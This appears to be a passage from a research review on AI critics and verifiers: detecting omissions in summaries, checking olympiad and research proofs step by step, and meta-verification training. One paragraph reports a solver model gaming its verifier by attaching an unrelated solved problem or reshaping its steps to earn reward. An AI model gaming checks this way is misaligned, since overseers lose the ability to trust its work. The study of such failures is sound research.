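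Books are harder, mainly because the evidence is difficult to find. FABLES, a 2024 dataset by Kim and colleagues, collected human judgements of claims in book summaries. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced a successor, FABLES+, with new summaries of 22 books. The books average 118,000 tokens (word fragments), and the summaries yielded 734 claims. A model had summarised each book in pieces and then summarised the summaries, so an error could enter at any stage.

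Their detection method, VeriTrail, works backwards through those stages. For each claim, a language model selects relevant sentences from the texts that fed into the final summary and judges whether they support the claim. It then does the same with the texts those were based on, until it reaches the book or repeatedly finds no support. A program numbers every sentence and discards any number the model makes up, so the evidence can't include an invented quotation. VeriTrail outperformed the existing methods that Metropolitansky and Larson tried.

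A rater can check a supported claim by reading the trail of sentences, and a contradicted claim by reading the passage that contradicts it. But some claims fail because the book never mentions them, so there is no passage to show. If the model wrongly rejects a claim because it overlooked the one sentence that supports it, only a reader of the whole book could catch the error. Evidence can also turn up in unexpected places. In a companion dataset about news stories, each claim came with the nine or ten articles most relevant to it, but for 13% of the claims those articles were not enough to determine whether the claim was supported.

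Some disputes remain even when everyone has the right passage. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) labelled which claims in the story summaries from the STORYSUMM experiment were subjective or ambiguous. It proposes having a model rewrite a doubtful claim instead of just marking it right or wrong. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a long text has many more valid summaries than a short one, which is one reason human evaluations of long summaries may be hard to reproduce.

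### Why omissions are harder to find and confirm

Omissions may be more common than invented statements, at least in medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements.

A rater can confirm a contradiction by comparing a sentence in the summary with a passage in the source. Confirming an omission takes more work, because the rater has to find the missing fact in the source, check that the summary doesn't express it in other words, and decide whether it was important enough to include. A good critique can help with the first two steps by quoting the source. Importance is harder to judge from the quoted passage alone, because it depends on what else the source contains.

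Models also disagree about which details are important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two advanced models grade the importance of the same medical details. The models' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 in a test with written grading rules, but that test used a different pair of models and different details.

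Fox and colleagues also ran the clearest comparison of how well a judge detects omissions and other errors. They took AI-style clinical notes, which summarise a conversation between doctor and patient, and checked them against the transcript. They then made flawed versions, removing one fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of a judge scored the flawed and original notes. Guessing would rank the flawed note lower 50% of the time. Depending on the version, the judge did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed.

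Judges built on a second family of models showed the same pattern. More reasoning time helped judges detect somewhat more omissions, but it also helped them detect other errors, so the gap remained. Omissions are probably harder to detect because they leave no text to examine. Fox and colleagues point to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine, in which models were much worse at identifying deleted text than inserted text, even with the original document beside the edited one. People may not share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors.

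Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note worked better than asking whether anything was missing.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | What the rater gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge asked for an overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate check of each fact, with a flag if a critical one is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation |
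| One long prompt that lists and checks the facts, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The method with separate checks catches fewer omissions than the long prompt, but it is the only one of the three that produces a critique.

These results complicate the 2022 finding that models could discriminate better than they could critique. For omissions, having to name specific facts improved the verdict. In a control experiment, Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, which raised its success at ranking the flawed note lower from 57% to 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on every fact raised it to 79%. Saunders and colleagues had anticipated that putting critiques into words might help a model discriminate, just as writing out steps helps it reason.

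The better methods still miss most omissions. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the long prompt caught 4 of 57 cases and the separate checks caught none. Widening the separate checks to include less important facts raised detection to 59%, but the checks then also flagged 36% of the sound notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions without asking a model for a judgement. The method changes one fact in the source, for example from three quarters to two thirds, and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the existing summary. If the summary left that fact out, the change should make little difference. In 80 pairs of meeting summaries where only one of each pair included a given fact, the method gave the omitting summary the higher omission score 76%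 to 83% of the time, against 64% for the best alternative that used only the text. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the score. After correction for this effect, an earlier version that changed the fact only once ranked the pair correctly only 59% to 62% of the time. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from wording, which is another case of a detector using a cue that isn't a flaw. Someone also has to choose the fact to test, so the method can't discover what is missing.

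Lin and colleagues studied omissions from summaries of hospital records, which are longer sources. They trained a small model on thousands of past admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would include in a summary. Their system, OmitEHR, takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and uses a language model to report those that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. A comparison system used a language model to judge importance instead. Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten reported omissions from each system for 25 patients.

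| System | Reported omissions | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 250 | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| Language model judging importance | 250 | 33.2% | 6.8% |

OmitEHR's precision is therefore about half if one expert's agreement is enough and about a quarter if it is not. The rival system's precision differs fivefold between the two standards. Learning from clinicians' past choices clearly worked better than relying on the language model to judge importance. The confirmations themselves are less certain, because the clinicians saw a model-written explanation with each candidate and the researchers included no false candidates as a check on the clinicians. The researchers also did not measure recall, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient. A novel contains many times more, so measuring how many omissions a critic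 of book summaries has missed would take a very large amount of reading.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A correct critique is useful only if it tells readers something they didn't know. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when this happens between models. A strong model answered a coding or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the strong model argued for its answer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer.

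The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed how often the judge's correct verdicts relied on its own reasoning instead of a summary of what the other models had written.

| Strong model and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
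|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critique. Because the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The first pairing's gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.

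In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but only three pairings succeeded. A critic is useful only if it can detect more than the judge already can, so a positive gap between discrimination and generation is not enough. In the three successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. If that also holds for summaries, a critic that rarely detects omissions will do little to help a judge detect them.

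The critic's first message accounted for all of the improvement. In the pairings where the critic helped, letting the two sides reply to each other left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

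## Finding the wrong step in a mathematical solution

A critic of a mathematical solution has no source text to compare it against, so the critic has to check the reasoning itself. The strongest models can usually recognize a flawed solution to a competition problem, but they are worse at identifying the wrong step. They still accept many flawed university-level proofs.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

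A program can check a numerical answer without anyone reading the steps, but a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails for almost every other fraction.

Models make less obvious mistakes of the same kind. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) list several common ones in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. A model may assume what it has to prove, test a few small cases and conclude that the pattern always holds, add a convenient assumption to the problem, or cite a theorem that doesn't exist. A solution with any of these mistakes can still reach the right number. A proof problem has no number to check, so someone has to judge the steps.

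### Scoring a step and explaining what is wrong with it

Two kinds of model can find the wrong step in a solution. A process reward model scores each step, and a cut-off turns the scores into verdicts. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about the steps before it gives a verdict, so it is the only one of the two that produces critiques. For the faulty solution of x² = 3x, a process reward model might give line 2 a score of 0.1, which shows a rater where to look. A generative verifier might write that line 2 divides by x, which could be 0, and the rater can check that claim.

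Process reward models became prominent with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. Their model picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers often generated labels automatically by having a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer rather than whether it is correct. A false step can get a good label if the model tends to recover from it. The method also needs a final answer, which proofs don't have.

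Process reward models and generative verifiers can both respond to style instead of content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to score well with a process reward model. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of its gain in score disappeared. The review also cites a study in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that don't write out their reasoning resisted them.

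### A benchmark of olympiad solutions

Older benchmarks for step checking mostly used easier problems with short answers. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released a harder one, Hard2Verify. They collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Labelling every step took 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees, more than 500 hours. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63 minutes.

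The annotators marked a step as correct only if it was true, followed from earlier correct steps and met the conditions of any theorem it used. They marked steps that depended on an error as wrong, even if the calculations in those steps were right. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on that one, it has seven wrong steps. The annotators marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong, and the published results imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

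Pandit and colleagues measured verifiers on correct and wrong steps separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct steps that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is therefore 1 − TNR. Two measures combine them:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of the correct steps but rejected only 14.1% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is (98.2 + 14.1) / 2, or 56.2%, and its balanced F1 is 2 × 98.2 × 14.1 / 112.3, or 24.7%. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all 1,860 steps that it judged correctly, is about 63%, which greatly overstates how well it verifies steps. A verifier that accepted every step would have an ordinary accuracy of 58%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0.

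| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 18.4% |

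The weakest verifiers marked nearly every step correct. The best verifiers did better almost entirely because they rejected more of the wrong steps.

Pandit and colleagues also had the verifiers name the first wrong step in each solution, which is also the task in an older benchmark, ProcessBench. The process reward model in the table scored a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, because it located the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

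Even GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions but correctly identified the first error in only 63%. Part of this gap is due to the prompt. When the researchers had GPT-5 label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, its balanced F1 on this task rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The verdict is also easier to get right, because the researchers counted a solution as rejected if the verifier objected to any step, so it could receive full credit for objecting to a sound one. *FaithSieve* (2026) addresses this by reporting two scores, one for the verdict and one that also requires identifying the exact step.

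Giving a verifier more time to reason helped. The balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on individual steps. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller version of the model brought almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many quick readings can't replace a careful one because a verifier has to work through a proof in order. They also found that verifiers caught errors more easily in the solutions of the weakest solver, Claude Sonnet 4, a pattern Saunders and colleagues had already seen with summaries.

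### Why high accuracy can mislead

Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade proofs by a weaker model. They collected 24 attempts at each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. It rejected the other 41, an accuracy of 85.4% (the paper misprints this as 87.2%). Showing it a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts didn't stop it from accepting flawed proofs.

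The same effect occurs with medical tests for rare diseases. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 proofs of hard problems, of which 5% are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct proofs and, like GPT-5 in this test, 14.6% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong proofs | 139 | 811 | 950 |
| All proofs | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

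Of the 1,000 proofs, 50 are correct. The verifier accepts 184 proofs, but only 45 of them, about a quarter, are correct. Its accuracy is 86%, while rejecting every proof would be 95% accurate. With the same error rates, 86% of the accepted proofs would be correct if half of the 1,000 had been correct. For 90% of accepted proofs to be correct in the original set, the verifier could accept no more than 5 of the 950 wrong proofs, or about 0.5%.

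The 14.6% is a rough estimate. Even if the 48 proofs are treated as independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 27%. At 7%, 40% of accepted proofs would be correct, and at 27%, only 15% would be. In either case, a developer who generates many attempts at a hard problem and trains on the accepted ones would be training mostly on wrong proofs that look right.

Mahdavi and colleagues saw something similar with real data when they tested a smaller verifier, Qwen3-30B, on competition proofs, few of which were correct. With one prompt, it accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt roughly tripled that share, to 58%, but the verifier then missed 13% of the correct proofs.

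A verifier can also score well without following the mathematics. On another set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejected a proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", accepted any other proof containing three hyphens in a row, and rejected the rest. The rule was right 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models whose proofs were more often correct used hyphens to separate sections.

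### Lenient judges of university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on harder material than school olympiads. Five models attempted 272 problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven models graded the same proofs.

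The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the least lenient of the seven models, but it still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but its wrong passes and wrong failures largely offset each other in that figure. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8.

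Leniency also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts' in combinatorics, while DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 lower in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that skip routine steps, while the models marked them down for it. Stricter grading rules barely changed the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts', which was 0.67 instead of 0.69.

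GPT-5 accepted 6% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, while the later GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the flawed proofs it judged. These rates are not directly comparable, because the problems, the proofs and the way researchers obtained the verdicts all differed. GPT-5 had to label every step, and one objection was enough to reject a solution. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the whole proof a single score, so a convincing overall structure could outweigh a gap.

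### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A rater who reads a verifier's critiques needs its reasons to be right as well as its verdicts. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) measures both. Experts with doctoral-level training read 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Kong and colleagues argue that labelling only the first error puts too much weight on trivial slips and can miss the flaw that invalidates the proof.

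Each verifier received two scores, one for its verdict alone and one for whether its explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Another model judged whether the explanations matched, a form of meta-verification, and agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
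|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9% |

In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a solution, its explanation didn't match the experts'. A rater who checked those explanations would have found them wrong or incomplete.

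The ranking changes if the goal is to give raters critiques they can trust. Given 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 would reject about 21 of the valid ones and 73 of the flawed ones. It would give the right reason for 55, or 58% of its rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject about 4 valid and 38 flawed proofs and give the right reason for 35, or 84%. GPT-5.5 finds more of the flaws, but Opus 4.8 reports far fewer false ones. Balanced F1, which puts GPT-5.5 well ahead, doesn't show this difference.

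Kong and colleagues analysed a set of GPT-5.5's verdicts on proofs. The model had rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a routine omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. It had also accepted 112 flawed proofs. About two thirds of these contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and most of the others were incomplete or referred to earlier steps incorrectly. GPT-5.5 rarely left its own proofs incomplete, so a model can miss a kind of error that it rarely makes itself.

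Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more flawed proofs. On a matched set of doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation across 11 models was 0.78, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both tasks. The correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21, partly because some of the best provers also rejected many valid proofs.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model gave different verdicts on repeated attempts, so the set contains a larger share of difficult cases than a random sample would.

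### Errors that look like background knowledge

The flaws that verifiers miss are often unjustified steps. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an openly available verifier, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

A false statement can be harder to catch when it looks like an established fact. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a small test in which a model that read each proof as a whole found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed used false mathematical claims, unfamiliar to the model, in arguments that looked rigorous. A verifier can miss such claims even after checking that each step follows from the one before.

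In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, wrote for questions from mathematicians' own research. They did not confirm any invented citations, but every proof relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify. For example, one proof called a claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but the claim was false and was what the question was testing.

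They also built a simple critic for this kind of flaw. It searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and had a model judge whether each sentence made an unsupported claim that the proof depended on. All five flaws it reported were real, but it found a flaw in only four of the eight proofs. It missed flaws that came without such a phrase, for example when a proof applied a genuine theorem where its conditions don't hold. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but they do show that a rater may need to consult the literature to check a critique of a proof, much as with a factual claim.

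### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models have not clearly done better on Hard2Verify than the 2025 models. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) tested four of them on judging whether each solution was entirely correct. Claude Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 86.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1% and Claude Opus 5 81.0%. GPT-5 had scored 89.7% a year earlier. The two papers used different prompts and settings, so the lower scores don't show that verifiers have got worse. The new models may also reject some solutions because of real errors that the annotators missed, which the benchmark would count against them.

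Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labelled proof steps without human annotators and found reason to doubt some of the labels. They had a model write each step of a proof both in prose and in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If Lean rejected a step, they labelled the corresponding prose as wrong. To check the labels, they gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of proofs without the labels. It found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled as wrong.

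Often the mathematics was sound and only the Lean version had failed, so the researchers removed the types of error where this was most common. But even in the two largest types they kept, Claude Opus 5 had judged 26 of 60 supposedly wrong steps to be sound, though it may have been mistaken about some of them. On the finished 200-proof benchmark, all four new models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. As verifiers improve, it becomes harder to tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake by the verifier or a wrong label in the benchmark.

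Planted errors avoid part of this difficulty, because the researchers know where they put them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger disagreements counting more. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. In the main comparison, models scored below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them. With both aids, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average, and Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. Neither was among the strongest models by October 2026.

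The most favourable recent result comes from research-level computer science. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) counted a proof as accepted if at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 runs passed it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. However, GPT-5.5 had also written the proofs and revised them in response to a verifier, so a larger share may have been correct before this judging than in the olympiad tests. The sample is also small. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, about one in 18 samples of ten would still contain only correct proofs.

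## Methods for making mathematical critiques more accurate

Verifiers that give the right verdict for the wrong reason may have learned to do so in training. A simple way to train a verifier is to show it proofs that experts have scored and reward it for predicting the scores. This reward depends only on the predicted score, so it doesn't favor true critiques over invented ones. If an expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that predicts 0 earns full reward whether it identifies the real error or objects to a correct step.

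### Rewarding a verifier for real flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in November 2025, describes this problem and a remedy. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0. The verifier read each proof, listed the flaws it found and gave a score of its own. Provided it followed the required format, it earned:

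reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. If the expert gives a proof 0, a verifier that predicts 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that predicts 1 gets 0.

The remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the flaws a verifier reports exist and justify its verdict. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains misstatements or its score doesn't fit the flaws it found. With m for this grade, the new reward is:

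reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The next table applies both formulas to a proof that should score 0 because it has a fatal error. It assumes that the meta-verifier grades correctly.

| What the verifier reports | Its score | Old reward | m | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
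| Only a real but minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because the two parts are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for invented flaws. A verifier that invents a minor flaw in a perfect proof and scores the proof 0.5 also earns nothing now, whereas before it earned 0.5.

After this training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. Raters who read the analyses should therefore see fewer invented flaws. However, the meta-verifier that gave the 0.96 also supplied the training reward. A model trained against a grader can learn to exploit that grader's mistakes, so some of the gain may come from analyses that convince the meta-verifier without being more accurate. Having experts grade the same analyses would show how much of the gain is real.

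The last row of the table points to another limit. The meta-verifier is instructed to pass any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore protects precision but not recall. Recall depends on the other half of the reward, which only requires the verifier to find enough flaws to justify the score, so a verifier that finds one of three fatal errors can still earn the full reward.

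Automatic passes also make the average harder to interpret. If 40% of the analyses reported no flaw and all scored 1, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.75 to about 0.93, a bigger improvement from a lower starting point than the overall average shows.

Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the model's reward on the proof's score and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment, measured with the same kind of product as before. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly identifies the fatal error receives 0.24, while one that declares the same proof correct receives 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the model still does best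 by fixing the flaws it finds.

### Labelling proofs by repeated checks

As a model gets better at writing proofs, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier examines that analysis several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these examinations confirm it.
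3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis identifies a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This works only if confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the reason for giving critiques to human raters. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no rate of agreement. The procedure's main weakness is that if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof is labelled correct and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

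Repeating a check is a good way to catch flaws that a verifier finds only occasionally. If one check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw and the checks are independent, 64 checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier hasn't learned that a theorem is false, all 64 checks may miss the flaw.

In its hardest test, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts then marked the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its proofs of these problems had passed every check, and for the other problems it had usually identified the real defects itself. These results cover few problems, but they are better evidence for the verifier than the 0.96 because experts marked the proofs.

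*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated checking improves labels for individual steps. The researchers had a model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the model's labels. The majority verdict agreed with theirs on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. However, majority voting can't correct a mistake that most of the checks share, and it had hardly helped on the harder problems of Hard2Verify.

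Rahman and colleagues found that labels from a checker given the correct final answer produced a slightly worse verifier than majority voting did. Having the answer led the checker to pass flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers and to fail sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

They also used their verifiers to reward a model that solves problems, and the solver learned to exploit them. In one version, it attached an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier graded that problem instead and gave full marks. Rules about answer format stopped this. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the solver broke simple operations into many trivial steps. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into a single step. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary solutions may therefore poorly predict its accuracy on solutions from a model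 trained to earn that verifier's reward.

### Splitting a proof into modules

A verifier can also do better if the proof itself is easier to check. Someone reading a long proof has to remember what the writer has assumed, what the writer has proved and where each assumption applies. In May 2026, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, proposed rewriting a proof as a set of modules. Each module has premises, a conclusion and an argument that leads from one to the other, all in ordinary mathematical language. The faulty solution of x² = 3x would look like this:

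> **Premises:** x is a number, and x² = 3x.
>
> **Conclusion:** x = 3.
>
> **Argument:** Divide both sides by x.

The argument needs the premise that x is not 0, and its absence is easier to notice when the premises are listed. Larger proofs need links between modules. A module can use another module's conclusion, and it can inherit premises from the part of the proof that contains it. The links can't form a loop, because that would make the argument circular.

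The method has four stages:

1. A language model translates the proof into modules. It can also compare the translation with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises and the statements of any modules that the argument uses, and it assumes that those statements are true.
3. The model reviews all the reported errors together and reaches a verdict. The user decides how strict this review should be, for example whether typos matter.
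4. The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

A solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad illustrates this. An early module proves that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later module treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier caught the mistake because it was given the earlier statement together with the argument that misused it.

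Barkallah and colleagues tested the modular method on the competition solutions in Hard2Verify. They compared it with having the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge the steps of the original solution. After eight runs, both approaches had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method had wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution.

Leaving out any part of the method gave worse results. Judging the translated proof in one go still worked better than judging the original, so some of the benefit comes from stating premises and conclusions clearly. However, if the model fills a gap while translating and doesn't mention it, the verifier will approve an argument that the original proof doesn't contain.

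Mistakes in research papers were much harder to find. The researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later announced a total of 109 mistakes in particular theorems or lemmas. Both approaches still missed about 40% of these mistakes after eight runs, although the modular one found more and raised fewer false alarms.

Both also reported several flaws per paper that matched no announced mistake. Some of these may have been real, because authors don't notice or announce every error, so the measured precision is a lower bound. The measured recall may be too high, because a verifier got credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection to the lemma was wrong.

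A third test also required critiques to give the right reason for faulting a proof. It used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research and referee the answers. The referees had found 24 distinct errors in these proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than GPT-5.4 mini, checked the proofs and could search the web. Another model then judged whether each critique described one of the 24 errors.

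| What GPT-5.5 checked, in a single run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The original proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| The proof in modules | 0.66 | 0.77 |

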